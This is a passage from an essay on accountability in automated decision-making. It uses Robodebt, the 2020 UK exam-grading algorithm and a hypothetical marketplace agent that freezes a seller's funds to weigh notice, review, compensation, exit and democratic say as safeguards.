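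In the emergency trial, 13.4% of patients assigned to PolyHeme died within 30 days, compared with 9.6% of the others. The difference could have been due to chance, but the trial failed to show that PolyHeme was safe enough, and the Food and Drug Administration declined to approve it.

### Letters about debts that did not exist

Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic instead of AI, but it is the clearest case of notice without justification. It averaged a year's earnings across its fortnights, which could create a debt for someone who had reported her income correctly. Suppose a woman earned nothing during 13 fortnights on benefits, but averaging made it look as if she had earned $1,000 in each. Under a simplified rule that cut her payment by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above $100, she would seem to have been overpaid $450 each fortnight, or $5,850 in total.

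The Australian government wrote to people before demanding money under the Robodebt scheme, but the Royal Commission into the scheme found in July 2023 that these letters protected people very poorly. The early letters did not clearly explain income averaging and left out the telephone number of the staff who dealt with such cases. Some went to old addresses, so people first heard of their debts from a debt collector. Those who did understand the letter often had to find payslips from several years earlier.

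That last demand reversed the burden of proof. The government needed evidence that a person owed it money, and an average is not evidence of what that person earned in a particular fortnight. The letters invited people to correct a calculation that the government had no right to rely on. The Commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

Lawyers inside the Department of Social Services warned in 2014 that the proposed use of averaging did not fit the legislation, but the proposal that went to Cabinet left this out. In 2018 an outside law firm also advised that the practice was unlawful, and the department left that advice in draft. The public could read about averaging in the ombudsman's report from April 2017, but not about the legal advice.

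People who appealed could win, but each successful appeal helped only the person who brought it. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that reviewed benefit decisions, set aside several debts in 2017 because averaging did not prove them. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at this level. The department didn't appeal to the level where a ruling would have been public, and it kept using averages for everyone else.

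Something similar happened at first in the Federal Court. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in 2019, the government recalculated it as zero, which left the court nothing to decide. The court finally ruled in Deanna Amato's case in November 2019, when the government conceded that her debt was invalid and the court formally declared it so. By then the government's most senior legal adviser had concluded that averaging was unlawful.

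A class action then covered people who had never appealed. The judge who approved the settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. The government cancelled or repaid the debts and added $112 million in compensation. After the Commission published its evidence of what officials had known, the claimants sought more compensation, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further $475 million. The Commission also heard from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

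### Getting a different result or changing the rule

The advice to send in payslips so that a debt could be recalculated was useful to someone with a Robodebt letter, but it took the unlawful method for granted. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* makes a similar, more general argument about explanations that tell a person what she would have to change to get a different result. These explanations help her reach her goal, but they also give the decision-maker power over how she lives. If a child protection system told parents they could keep their child by moving house or starting mental health treatment, the parents would hardly be free to ignore it, and they could not tell whether the advice made sense.

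The seller might learn that she would have received only a warning with five refund demands instead of nine. She might then accept fewer orders or refund dishonest buyers to keep her count down. If enough sellers did this, the threshold would start to look like a good measure of honesty, because only sellers who had not heard about it would exceed it.

Pamuk wants governments instead to justify whole systems to the public by explaining what a system is for, which mistakes its designers chose to tolerate, and who gains and loses from it. In 2020 the British government cancelled school-leaving exams because of the pandemic and used an algorithm to assign grades. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected. Good students at large state schools lost the most, though they had no control over the size of their schools. Once officials explained how their wish to prevent grade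 inflation had led to this pattern, the public could see what to object to. The government abandoned the grades within days.

Individual results also mattered in that case. Hundreds of thousands of students received theirs on the same morning and could compare them, whereas Robodebt letters arrived one at a time over several years, and many recipients assumed they had made a mistake. People can more easily challenge a rule when they know what it did to them and to others.

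Technical openness does not necessarily start that public argument. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses an algorithm to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. The county has released much of its data and invited outside evaluations, but researchers still disagree about whether the tool reduces or increases racial bias. Pamuk thinks the county has never justified its choices in a forum that would reach the families most affected.

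The public also needs some of the original records, not only the institution's explanations of them. In *Reclaiming transparency*, Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022) argue that explaining records while keeping them hidden lets the powerful select what people hear. They regard disclosure as only the first phase of accountability, after which parliaments, courts and journalists must question the information and be able to impose consequences. Their argument fits Robodebt, where the published method mattered less than the legal advice officials withheld.

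Lazar gives a reason why everyone is owed such openness. If the suspended seller really is a fraudster, she may have no complaint about losing her account, but honest sellers can still object if the agent caught her by applying a rule that nobody had the right to impose.

### Adding safeguards to the seller's case

Suppose the marketplace starts with the power to decide and no safeguards. Its agent freezes the seller's $4,180 overnight and tells her nothing. The marketplace can then add safeguards one at a time.

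With *notice*, she learns in advance that an agent may freeze her balance, and afterwards that it has done so. This lets her protect some of her money and respond quickly. But, like someone who received a Robodebt letter, she may have learned only that the marketplace is using a rule it has no right to use.

The marketplace stops the agent from using postcodes and limits it to grounds that honest sellers and buyers can both accept as relevant to fraud. This removes her complaint that the agent is punishing her for where she lives, but she can still object that it got her case wrong, since two of the nine demands concern the same camera and the agent never opened her delivery receipts.

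A reviewer from outside the fraud team, who can reverse the decision, now examines the log, has the case rerun and restores her mistakenly suspended account after two weeks. This is more than the human intervention that Article 22 safeguards promise. But at a profit of $150 a day, she has already lost $2,100. Other sellers may be losing money through the same error, so the reviewer also needs the power to send the rule back for correction. Abiri likewise calls for remedies that fix both the outcome and the rule.

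*Compensation.* The marketplace pays her the $2,100. This gives it a financial reason to make fewer mistakes, but a weaker one if it pays only sellers who win an appeal. If 100 of 1,000 suspensions are wrong, it would owe $210,000, but if only 24 of those sellers win, it pays $50,400. It could instead pay everyone affected whenever it discovers a faulty rule, as happened in the Robodebt settlement. The seller could still object that nobody asked her, since paying for her loss afterwards isn't the same as getting her permission.

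*A real chance to leave.* If the seller knows she could easily move her ratings and customers to a marketplace where employees decide suspensions, and she stays, she has come close to consenting, much as both parties do when they choose the AI Arbitrator. She then has little reason to complain about future decisions. But the threat of leaving may not improve the rules for those who stay. The American Prospect points out that a company in a restricted market may prefer to lose its difficult customers. The chance to leave also doesn't help the man whose camera she was selling, because he never joined the marketplace.

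*A say in the rules.* Sellers could elect representatives who must approve any change to the agent's powers. Abiri suggests a weaker version, in which people can petition for a change and the rule-maker has a duty to respond, but this still leaves the marketplace in charge. With a binding vote, a seller may be outvoted, but she can no longer say that others set the terms without her. An elected council of sellers would not represent buyers or the man with the camera, which is one reason to prefer democratic authorisation. Someone who thinks that only individual consent creates authority would still object.

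The order affects how much each safeguard is worth. Sellers can make little use of a vote if they don't know how the agent treats them, or of an appeal if they don't know it has judged them. Giving sellers notice, reasons, review and compensation all improve how the marketplace uses its power over them, but only the chance to leave and a say in the rules affect whether it is entitled to that power.

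### Stakes and second chances

How many of these safeguards the seller can reasonably demand depends on what she might lose and whether she can get it back.

| What the agent does | Can the marketplace undo it? | What it should do first |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses her claim for $12 in postage | Yes, by paying her | Publish the rule and offer a simple appeal |
| Holds the disputed sums for three days | Mostly, by releasing them with interest | Warn sellers in advance that this can happen |
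| Suspends her account and freezes her balance | Only in part, because buyers may not return | Have a person hear her side, unless a theft is under way |
| Tells other marketplaces that she is a fraudster | Hardly at all | Give her a full hearing before it sends anything |

Notice and an appeal are probably enough for the postage claim. The seller can absorb a $12 loss, and asking every seller to approve each small rule would cost more than it protected.

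The speed of a suspension review can matter as much as its quality. If a suspended business owner has weekly bills of $1,000 and savings of $2,000, a correct decision after two weeks saves her business, but the same decision after five weeks may come too late.

A sudden attack by fraudsters is the case most like emergency research, because the marketplace has no time to ask anyone for consent. It could copy much of the federal rule by limiting freezes to the emergency, telling sellers as soon as possible, letting them object and having an independent monitor who can stop the agent. The comparison fails in one important respect, because emergency researchers may enrol a patient only if the treatment might benefit her, while freezing an honest seller's money mainly protects other people. The marketplace should therefore keep such freezes very short and compensate every honest seller they affect,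 without waiting for an appeal.

Sending an accusation to other marketplaces is the hardest decision to reverse. Some recipients will miss the correction, and others may already have closed the accused person's account. An appeal comes too late to prevent this, so the accused person has to get a hearing before the accusation is sent.
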